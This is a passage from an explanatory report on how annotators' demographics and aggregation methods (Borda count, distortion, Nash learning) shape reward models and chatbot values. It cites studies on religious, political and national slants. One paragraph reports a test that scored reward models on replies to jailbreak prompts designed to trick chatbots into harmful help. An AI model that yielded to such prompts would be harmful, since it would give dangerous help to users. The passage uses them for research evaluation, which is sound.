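The error is the pool's excess of secular annotators multiplied by the gap between the two groups' preferences. Here that is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

| Gap between the groups | Error if the pool is 10 points too secular | Error if the pool is 40 points too secular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 20 points | 2 points | 8 points |
| 40 points | 4 points | 16 points |

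Pooling gives the right answer if the two groups have the same preferences, even if the pool is entirely secular. It also gives the right answer if secular people supply the right share of the labels, however far apart the groups are. This is the share of labels, not the share of people. A company that knows its annotators' groups can correct a wrong share by weighting the labels.

An error changes the winning reply only if the majorities in the two groups prefer different replies. If 70 per cent of secular annotators and 55 per cent of religious ones choose the secular reply, it wins in any mixture of the two groups.

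Later training can enlarge the error. In the simple calculation with a penalty weight of β, a model that starts with even odds gives the secular reply 56 per cent of the time when β is 1, compared with 48 per cent if the pool were balanced. When β is 0.25, the figures are 72 and 42 per cent, so the error grows from eight points to 30.

The larger group doesn't always win, even when annotators choose between only two replies. Suppose religious annotators supply 60 per cent of the labels but choose the religious reply only 55 per cent of the time, while secular annotators choose the secular reply 90 per cent of the time. The secular reply then gets 63 per cent of the labels (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9). A group's influence is its share of the labels multiplied by how far its choices are from an even split. The religious group moves the result 3 points towards the religious reply (0.6 × 5), and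 the secular group moves it 16 points towards the secular reply (0.4 × 40).

A balanced pool removes the error but doesn't protect minorities. If a minority disagrees with an equally united majority, accurate labels still favour the majority's reply, unless developers choose a training objective that gives minorities extra protection.

### Three or more replies

When there are more than two replies, the reward model has to turn many pairwise results into a single set of scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, with "hidden context", Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, the average rate at which each reply beats the others. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator is.

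The proof assumes that the number of labels is unlimited, that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

Training raises a response's score if the reward model predicts fewer wins for it than the labels contain, and lowers the score if the model predicts more. It stops when the predicted number of wins for each response matches the actual number. A response with more wins overall therefore ends up with a higher score, even if it lost to a lower-scoring response when annotators compared the two directly.

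Suppose annotators compare a secular reply (A), a reply that mentions both faith and time (B) and a religious reply (C). A secular majority of 55 per cent ranks them A, B, C, while the religious minority of 45 per cent ranks them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: secular | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B: mentions both | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C: religious | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

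B comes first, although most annotators prefer A to both alternatives. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each response as tying with itself, which changes the numbers but not the order.) The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.53 points above A, so the reward model predicts that B will beat A 63 per cent of the time, but in the labels B beats A only 45 per cent of the time. No three scores can match all three pairwise results, and the best fit overestimates B against A because B always beats C.

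If the model never writes the religious reply, C, only A and B remain, and A wins by 55 to 45. Leaving out C changes the winner even though nobody ranked it first. This makes the shortage of traditional candidate responses more serious for religious annotators. They can't choose a religious reply, and compromise replies may also score lower without easy wins over it.

The same arithmetic shows how large a united group must be to be certain of winning. Suppose that a share w of the labels comes from people who all rank A first. A's Borda count is then at least w. With m candidates, the strongest possible rival comes second for all of those people and first for everyone else, so its count is 1 − w/(m − 1). A is certain to beat it only if w is greater than (m − 1)/m. This threshold is half of the labels with two candidates, two-thirds with three, three-quarters with four and eight-ninths with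 nine. Four and nine are the smallest and largest numbers of responses that InstructGPT's annotators ranked at once. Smaller groups will often win too, but they are not certain to.

Real reward models don't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, because annotators see only a few responses to each prompt and a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores closely followed the Borda count in a small test with simulated people. Half of these people valued certain options highly, and the other half gave them no value.

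They also tested pooling on Anthropic's public data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others reward harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that a prompt no longer revealed which standard applied. They then used three reward models to score 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52 per cent of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness labels in 4 per cent, and the one trained on the pooled labels in 25 per cent. The pooled labels were split about evenly between the two standards, and neither standard prevailed in every case.

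### Which responses annotators compare

The Borda count is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents appear most often. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that the popular method of training directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model, also follows the Borda count. They then show that a small change can be enough to produce a different winner.

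In their example, two types of people are equally common and rate three responses as follows:

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2 per cent of the candidates and the other two are equally common, response 2 wins. Raising response 3's share to 4 per cent makes response 1 win, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more labels doesn't prevent this. Such a small change is enough because the two leading responses are almost tied in this example.

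Pooling can also favour a response that no group likes best. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning favoured each answer, then treated the answers as competing responses. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. Averaging the groups' estimated ratings instead favoured "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared also changed the Borda winner.

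Democrats were the largest group, at 48 per cent, but their first choice did not come first under Borda. Shirali and colleagues call this pattern "mediocrity promotion". The example is somewhat artificial, because the respondents were describing their own plans and never compared the answers in pairs. Whether mediocrity promotion is a fault depends on the subject. A middling answer about cars may please nobody, but a condolence message acceptable to both religious and secular people may be a good default.

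### The same problem in survey experiments

Political scientists have argued about a similar average. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two profiles, such as election candidates, whose traits the researchers vary at random. Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect, which is how much a trait changes the rate at which people choose a profile, averaged over people and over the profile's other traits. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that this average can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if everyone answers rationally.

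Suppose 60 per cent of voters choose by party, and choose the man when both candidates belong to the same party. The other 40 per cent care only about gender and always choose the woman. When a man and a woman from the same party compete, the man gets 60 per cent of the votes. When their parties differ, voters in the first group back the candidate from the party they prefer. That candidate is the man half the time, so he gets 30 per cent of the votes on average. If the two situations are equally common, men win 45 per cent of the votes and women 55 per cent. An experiment with these voters would find an advantage for women, even though most of the voters would choose the man if the candidates were otherwise alike.

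This can also happen with chatbot replies, with length in place of party and religious tone in place of gender. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators choose the shorter reply, or the religious one when the lengths match, while the other 40 per cent always choose the secular reply. The pooled labels then favour secular replies because tone matters more to the minority's choices, even though most annotators prefer religious replies of the same length.

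*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average, arguing that it measures how a trait changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, however much voters differ and however strongly they feel. It also argues that real elections almost never offer two candidates who differ in only one respect. Both sides can be right, because vote share and majority preference are different quantities. A pooled reward score likewise contains information about how often a reply wins against the available alternatives, but it is not a record of what most people want.

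The mix of profiles also matters, a problem de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai examine. In the example above, the man would win if the two candidates always belonged to the same party. For preference labels, the mix of candidate responses matters in the same way.

### How much a choice matters

A preference label records which reply someone chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. The company that runs it asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college.

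Suppose that 80 per cent of the students are rich, and that reading about the grant lowers each rich student's satisfaction by one point and raises each poorer student's by ten. Mentioning the grant would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of the students would label against it. A representative sample wouldn't solve this, because poorer students would still be a minority.

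More labels of the same kind can't solve it either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two cases, in which the numbers are the value that people place on reply B compared with reply A:

| | Half of the people | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Second case | +1 | −3 | −1 |

B is better on average in the first case and worse in the second. But exactly half of the people choose B in both cases, so the labels are identical, and any given method of training on them must give the same answer in both.

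Pooling can go wrong even when the majority and the average favour the same reply. In another of their examples, reply A is worth 10 points to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest. Reply B is worth 3 points to 90 per cent and 1 point to the rest, and reply C is worth 2 points to everyone. A has by far the highest average value, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each alternative. Yet B has the highest Borda count, because it beats C 90 per cent of the time.

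Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same pattern for every response. This assumption is reasonable for random differences in taste but fits a cleavage poorly, because religious and secular people will probably disagree more about a reply that mentions God than about one that recommends a good night's sleep.

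The Borda count tends to give very strong preferences less weight than an average of people's satisfaction would. This harmed the poorer students in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, but they point out that it can also be good, because a chatbot that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

In these examples, people always choose the reply they value more. Real annotators are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strongly they feel. Someone who cares a great deal will nearly always make the same choice, while someone who barely cares may choose almost at random.

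Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by their average value to the population if there are at least two types of people and nobody records who gave which label. This holds for the Bradley–Terry formula and any other formula in which the chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with its value.

Developers could recover some of the missing information, without knowing an annotator's name or religion, by asking each person to judge two similar pairs of replies. One label per person can't show whether a 70 per cent majority for the secular reply comes from people who are all somewhat torn or from two groups who are both certain. With two labels, people who are torn would choose the same kind of reply both times in only 58 per cent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), while people who are certain would always do so.

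Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much people disagree and to correct the training calculation. The correction is approximate, but the developer only needs to know which labels form a pair, and PRISM and Community Alignment both record this.

### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much the missing information can cost. They suppose that each response gives each person a satisfaction between 0 and 1, written u, and that people choose according to their own version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

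P(a person chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u(a) − u(b))))

The number k measures how reliably people choose the reply they like more. If k is 5, someone who finds one reply perfect and the other worthless chooses the better one 99 per cent of the time, while someone who sees a difference of only 0.1 chooses the better one 62 per cent of the time.

A method's distortion is the best average satisfaction that any model could achieve, divided by the average that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could be only half as satisfied as they might have been. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below this level, even with unlimited labels:

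(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for changing the model, the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at most the square of that figure.

| k | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. This seems odd, but perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about intensity.

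The proof of the lower limit relies on a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose k is 5 and a fifth of people get satisfaction of 1 from one special reply and 0 from every other reply. Everyone else gets 0 from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special reply, but the majority chooses against it only 62 per cent of the time, so every comparison splits about evenly. No method can find the special reply from these labels, although it gives average satisfaction of 0.20 and the others give 0.08.

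The penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour can make matters much worse. Suppose again that k is 5, and that there are three replies:

| | Satisfaction for 97% of people | Satisfaction for 3% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reply B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Reply C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Nearly all the comparisons set A or B against C. Both usually lose, but B wins 3.6 per cent of the time and A only 3.2 per cent, because the tiny minority always supports B, so B gets a higher score. If the model almost never wrote C before training, the penalty prevents it from learning to write C often, and it learns to write B rather than A. Pooling then favours the preference of 3 per cent of people over that of the other 97 per cent.

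For RLHF with a penalty, distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. The example needs a large mismatch between the candidate responses and the model's usual replies. A company can avoid that mismatch by having annotators compare the model's own replies, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion could be in that case.

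They also analysed Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat on average. It achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the penalty, but it can still choose the majority's favourite over a compromise or a minority's favourite. In the earlier example with secular, mixed and religious replies, it would choose the secular reply, because 55 per cent of annotators prefer it to each alternative.

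A method can also do well on average while serving one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not the groups within it. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which means the best single policy for that group would have given it 28 per cent more satisfaction. A method that could treat groups differently reduced the figure to 1.08. These losses are far smaller than the theoretical worst cases, though people may feel less strongly about coffee than about religion.

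All these calculations assume that one person's satisfaction can be added to another's. Someone who rejects that assumption could still accept that labels omit intensity, but would need a different way to measure the loss.

### Several divisions at once

The group that benefits from pooling can change from one prompt to the next, because different divisions matter for different subjects. For example, an annotator may hold the minority view on religion but the majority view on education.

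Suppose a pool is 60 per cent secular and 60 per cent graduates. Religion decides people's preferences on one prompt, education decides them on another, and every group is completely united. If the two divisions cross-cut fully, the results are:

| Group | Share of the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secular graduates | 36% | Win both |
| Secular non-graduates | 24% | Win on religion only |
| Religious graduates | 24% | Win on education only |
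| Religious non-graduates | 16% | Lose both |

Secular graduates always win, though they make up only about a third of the pool. If the divisions reinforced each other, so that every graduate was secular and every non-graduate religious, 40 per cent of annotators would lose both times.

Pooling is most likely to favour the same people repeatedly where cleavages reinforce each other. American views on religion, abortion and homosexuality tend to go together, so the same annotators could be outvoted on all three. But a company could infer little from their religion about whether they would also be outvoted on recipes or travel plans.

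### Incentives to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three replies, the secular majority's favourite lost to the mixed reply, which mentions both faith and time. If everyone in that majority claimed to prefer the religious reply, their least favourite, to the mixed one, the mixed reply's Borda count would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, and the secular reply would win with 0.55.

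This trick needs at least three replies. With only two, annotators who choose the reply they like less make it more likely to win. The trick also needs more than 35 per cent of all annotators to misreport for the secular reply to win.

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to online ratings, where some users give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. They propose asking annotators to spread probabilities over several answers to show how much they like each one. Annotators would also face a cost, set so that honest reporting is always their best strategy. The proof assumes annotators care about both this cost and how far the pooled result is from their own opinion.

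Contractors may care little about the pooled result, because they label for pay and may never use the finished chatbot. The incentive to manipulate the result is probably stronger for ordinary users who rate replies, or for a political group that organises its members to rate them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

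A concentrated pool would make manipulation easier. About 20 people supplied 80 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 pool. In a pool like that, nine of those 20 could together supply more than 35 per cent of the labels.

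## Do trained models take on the preferences of the people who labelled?

Models do take on some preferences of the people who label their training data, but the effects researchers have measured are small. For instance, models trained only on women's ratings scored three or four percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained only on men's. Models also get values from their base models, the example answers they learn to imitate and their developers' later choices.

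### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Each person rated five chatbot replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

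All the prompts concerned gender. To get varied replies, the researchers used a model without safety filters and sometimes told it to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy. The replies therefore differed in their values, unlike many ordinary sets of candidate responses. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed roughly 85 per cent of the time.

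Some of this disagreement followed group lines. The reported differences come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they are probably changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. The last column shows what that would mean if half of the second group gave a reply a high rating:

| Groups compared | Quality rated | Reported difference | Share of the first group giving a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
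| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher | 56% |
| Black and white participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
| Black and white participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| People aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower | 37% |

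Most of these gaps are between 5 and 11 points. The other 13 combinations of trait and quality showed no clear difference.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models and had GPT-4o-mini score the new replies. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85 per cent of the time.

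| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the models | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The intervals, calculated from the reported p-values, cover variation between models but not between samples of participants. Only 138 of the participants were Black, for example, and a different 138 might have produced different models.

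Compared with the overall effect of training, these effects are small for toxicity but not for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the political and ethnic gaps are more than half that size.

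Conservatives and Black participants gave the replies higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. In all three comparisons, the group that rated the replies more harshly produced the model with the better score. One possible explanation is that lenient ratings change a model less. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, uses a standard for emotional awareness closer to that of liberal and white participants. The models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings might then have learned a different kind of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini scored lower.

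The models showed no sign of absorbing a group's general outlook. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored no higher on emotional awareness than those trained on men's, and the political and ethnic gaps in emotional awareness did not appear in toxicity.

Members of the same group also disagreed with each other a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from many conflicting judgements.

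### Handling disagreement

The same study compared five ways of dealing with conflicting toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each one lowered toxicity compared with a model that had no such training:

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
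| Use only replies that everyone rated the same | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information.

Majority vote may have done worse than keeping every rating because it deletes a minority's view, while averaging preserves some of it. If two people rate a reply's toxicity as 1 and a third rates it as 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average is 2.3, which rounds to 2. Having more data could also explain part of the gap, since majority vote leaves at most one rating per reply instead of about three, and people agreed fully on only about 15 per cent of the replies. But this explanation is less likely, because averaging also leaves one rating per reply and did almost as well as keeping them all.

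Keeping every rating is still a form of pooling, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent each group more fairly.

Technical choices about how to collect and combine ratings can matter more than who the annotators are. Using all the ratings instead of the majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one lowered it by 0.044.

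### From single groups to mixed pools

A company's pool normally contains several groups, but Ali and colleagues didn't vary a group's share within a mixed pool. If the effect grew in proportion to the share, raising women's share from 50 to 70 per cent would lower toxicity by about 0.007 (0.2 × 0.035). This is only a guide, because training can enlarge or shrink an imbalance in the labels.

The study also doesn't cover religion or class. Its prompts were all about gender, and women and men may disagree more about that than about recipes or travel plans.

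### Do neutral conversations carry national traits?

An annotator's background could influence a model even when the conversations aren't about politics. For example, if British annotators tend to favour a certain style, a model might pick up British opinions along with that style.

In a small experiment, researchers selected about 600 pairs of preferred and rejected replies from each of the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. The pairs came from PRISM conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. The researchers trained a separate copy of a very small Qwen model on each country's pairs, then compared the four models' answers to international survey questions with those given by people in each country.

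The models showed no reliable sign of having picked up national opinions. The American and British models matched their own country's opinions slightly better than those of the other three countries, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, by 0.03 and 0.02. All four differences were small enough to be due to chance.

You would expect this pattern if the annotators' country made no difference. All four models matched American and British opinions best, so the American and British models were bound to appear aligned with opinion in their own countries. The British model even matched Chilean opinions slightly better than the Chilean model did.

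The researchers found small differences in style. The American model used more colons, and the British model used more question marks. But a program built to tell the two models' replies apart was right only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing "American".

This is weak evidence against the transfer of national traits, because an experiment with 600 pairs and such a small model could easily have missed a modest effect.

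### Example answers and preference labels

Preference labels are used late in training, after the model has learned to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions through both stages. They repeatedly asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

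Training on example answers changed the models quickly. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally after training on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5. Most of this change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a collection of AI-generated tasks and answers, its share of neutral answers barely changed, but its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

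The people who supply example answers may therefore influence a model's values more than those who compare replies. Example answers can also come from another model. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, so a model trained on them can pick up the tendencies of another company's model.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained models on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, using three methods: PPO, which uses a reward model, and DPO and SimPO, which learn directly from pairs of replies. The table shows how many percentage points the share of supportive answers rose by:

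| Subject | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

They describe the changes from this stage as minimal, which fits some of the results but not a rise of 20 or 27 points on climate change. The choice of method matters, since all three methods used the same preference data.

They attribute the smaller changes to the nearly identical values expressed by the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets. When they built a dataset in which the two replies differed in values, preference training could change the model's positions. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that labels change a model's values more when the candidate responses vary.

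### Whose opinions do existing models match?

Researchers have also compared finished models with opinion surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) scored how closely models' answers to survey questions matched those of different groups of Americans. These are the results by education for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI trained with human feedback:

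| Respondents' education | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.810 | 0.664 |
| High school graduate | 0.803 | 0.669 |
| College graduate | 0.793 | 0.695 |
| Postgraduate | 0.784 | 0.703 |

The base model was closest to the least educated people, and the feedback-trained model was closest to postgraduates. This fits OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT annotators, in which most respondents had degrees.

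But the trained model was further from every group, including postgraduates, than the base model was. OpenAI's guidelines or the example answers could also explain why it was closer to some groups than others. The smallest trained model in the comparison, text-ada-001, remained closest to the least educated people.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from the same survey collection, mostly with data from the third quarter of 2024. Elle paired each question with each possible answer, recorded the reward scores and converted them into percentages, so that a higher score gave an answer a larger share.

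The reward models showed quite a different pattern from text-davinci-003. They best matched the opinions of people from the American South with little formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. This result would be hard to explain if educated annotators always pulled models towards educated people's opinions.

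The seven reward models ranked income groups in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.91 between their rankings. The correlation was 0.42 for education groups and 0.30 for ethnic groups, so one model's ranking of those groups is a poor predictor of another's.

Part of the ranking may come from how the test works. The alignment score measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match a group's:

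alignment = 1 − average of (distance between the answers / largest possible distance)

A model that favours neither answer to a two-answer question gives each a 50 per cent share. Its alignment is 0.95 with a group split 55 to 45 and 0.60 with a group split 90 to 10, so it looks closer to the more divided group. If poorer respondents are more divided and some religious groups are more united, a reward model that only weakly favours some answers over others would produce a ranking like Elle's. The same effect could explain why the davinci base model looked closest to the least educated people.

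A low rank for a religious group therefore doesn't show that the annotators were secular, and it may not even show that the reward model strongly favours secular answers.

### What comes from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may have leanings before it is trained on any labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They compared how ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, scored single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

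Reward models based on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those based on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, such as "success". An earlier comparison looked at two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, and the one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

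The reward models also differed on moral foundations, which are among the values that divide voters. When the question was about something good, the Llama versions ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher.

Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data to test how far labels can override such leanings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That much data didn't close the gap between either model and a third one, based on Alibaba's Qwen.

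These results show that labels matter too. Training raised the Gemma version's scores for words about achievement and the Llama version's scores for words about relationships. Companies may also have enough labels to overcome some leanings inherited from the base model. Anthropic's public dataset alone contains about 169,000 comparisons. However, two reward models trained with a method designed to preserve more of the base model still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

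Single words are a narrow test, though earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers.

The base model has a second influence, because reward training adjusts its existing habits. Suppose, in the simple calculation used earlier, that 70 per cent of annotators choose the secular reply and the penalty weight β is 1. The odds of the secular reply then rise by a factor of 2.33:

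| How often the model gave the secular reply before reward training | How often it gives it afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% |

The same annotators can therefore leave one company with a mostly religious chatbot and another with an almost entirely secular one.

### What developers choose

Developers also shape a model's answers through written guidelines, hidden instructions and access to web search. A test before the 2026 US midterm elections shows that these influences can be hard to separate.

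Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), an account of a TechCrunch report, describes a test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo told OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of hundreds of races. When they chose between the major parties, GPT picked the Democrat 97 per cent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 per cent.

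These percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. Each model gave 1,437 answers about 479 races, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's data. GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 per cent of all its answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66 per cent.

OpenAI and SpaceXAI could have used annotators with opposite politics, but their models' web searches also returned different sources. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers, while GPT's came largely from Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

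Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races and a Republican in one, and declined to answer in the other five. Grok declined in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights" (the numbers a model learns during training) and that Grok's comes from its searches.

The conclusion about GPT is stronger than the one about Grok, which refused so often that the second test shows little about which party it would favour without search. That test also gave the models the candidates' names, so removing search wasn't the only change. Each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of text that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see, and which might have contained instructions from the developer.

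Even if GPT's political lean is in its weights, it didn't necessarily come from annotators. The pretraining text, the example answers, the preference labels and any AI feedback all change the weights.

A model's apparent slant can also change quickly. In the research behind *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans rated the 2025 version of Grok the most left-wing major model. Its answers to disputed political questions aren't directly comparable with its choice of candidates a year later. But if its politics did reverse, the cause is more likely to be a decision by its developer, possibly including hiring different annotators, than a gradual change in annotators' values.

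Search won't always shift a model in the political direction its developer's reputation suggests. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, traced the sources five models used when voters asked about Senate races, and found that Grok often used the New York Times.

Users can also influence the answers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of past conversations turned on and off. Preliminary results show that memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This effect is small, but it required no new labels.

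AI judges found an outright recommendation in only two of ChatGPT's 576 answers to these people's requests for voting advice. So forcing a model to choose can reveal a lean that rarely appears in ordinary use. The ChatGPT and Grok apps also refused to answer Convovo's question, and OpenAI objected that a test through its developer interface doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users see.

### Why a slant does not identify its cause

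Suppose a chatbot gives the secular reply to a prompt 97 per cent of the time. In the simple calculation, this could happen because 70 per cent of annotators chose that reply and a weak penalty (β of 0.25) enlarged their lead. Or the annotators could have been evenly divided, and the base model already gave that reply 97 per cent of the time. Changing the mix of annotators would address the cause only in the first case.

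Finding the cause requires changing one part of the process while keeping the others fixed. Outsiders can vary search or memory this way, and researchers can experiment with open base models. For a commercial chatbot, only the developer can retrain the same model on labels from a different mix of people and compare the results.

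## Whose preferences should the labels represent?

Whose preferences the labels should represent depends on the task. To judge whether computer code works, a company needs annotators who can tell, whatever their religion or class. But when annotators choose between a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user, no expert can say which is correct, so it matters much more whom the annotators represent.

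Even then, a pool is biased only relative to a target population, the people whose preferences the labels should represent. Suppose half the annotators in a pool have no religion. That share is about right for New Zealand, where 51 per cent of people had no religious affiliation in 2020, according to Pew Research Center. It is far too low for China, where the figure was 90 per cent. It is about twice the share for the world, where Pew Research Center (2025) counted 1.9 billion unaffiliated people, roughly a quarter of humanity.

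### Three models of annotation

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In the extension model, they apply the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to decide. The developer can overrule any label it disagrees with.

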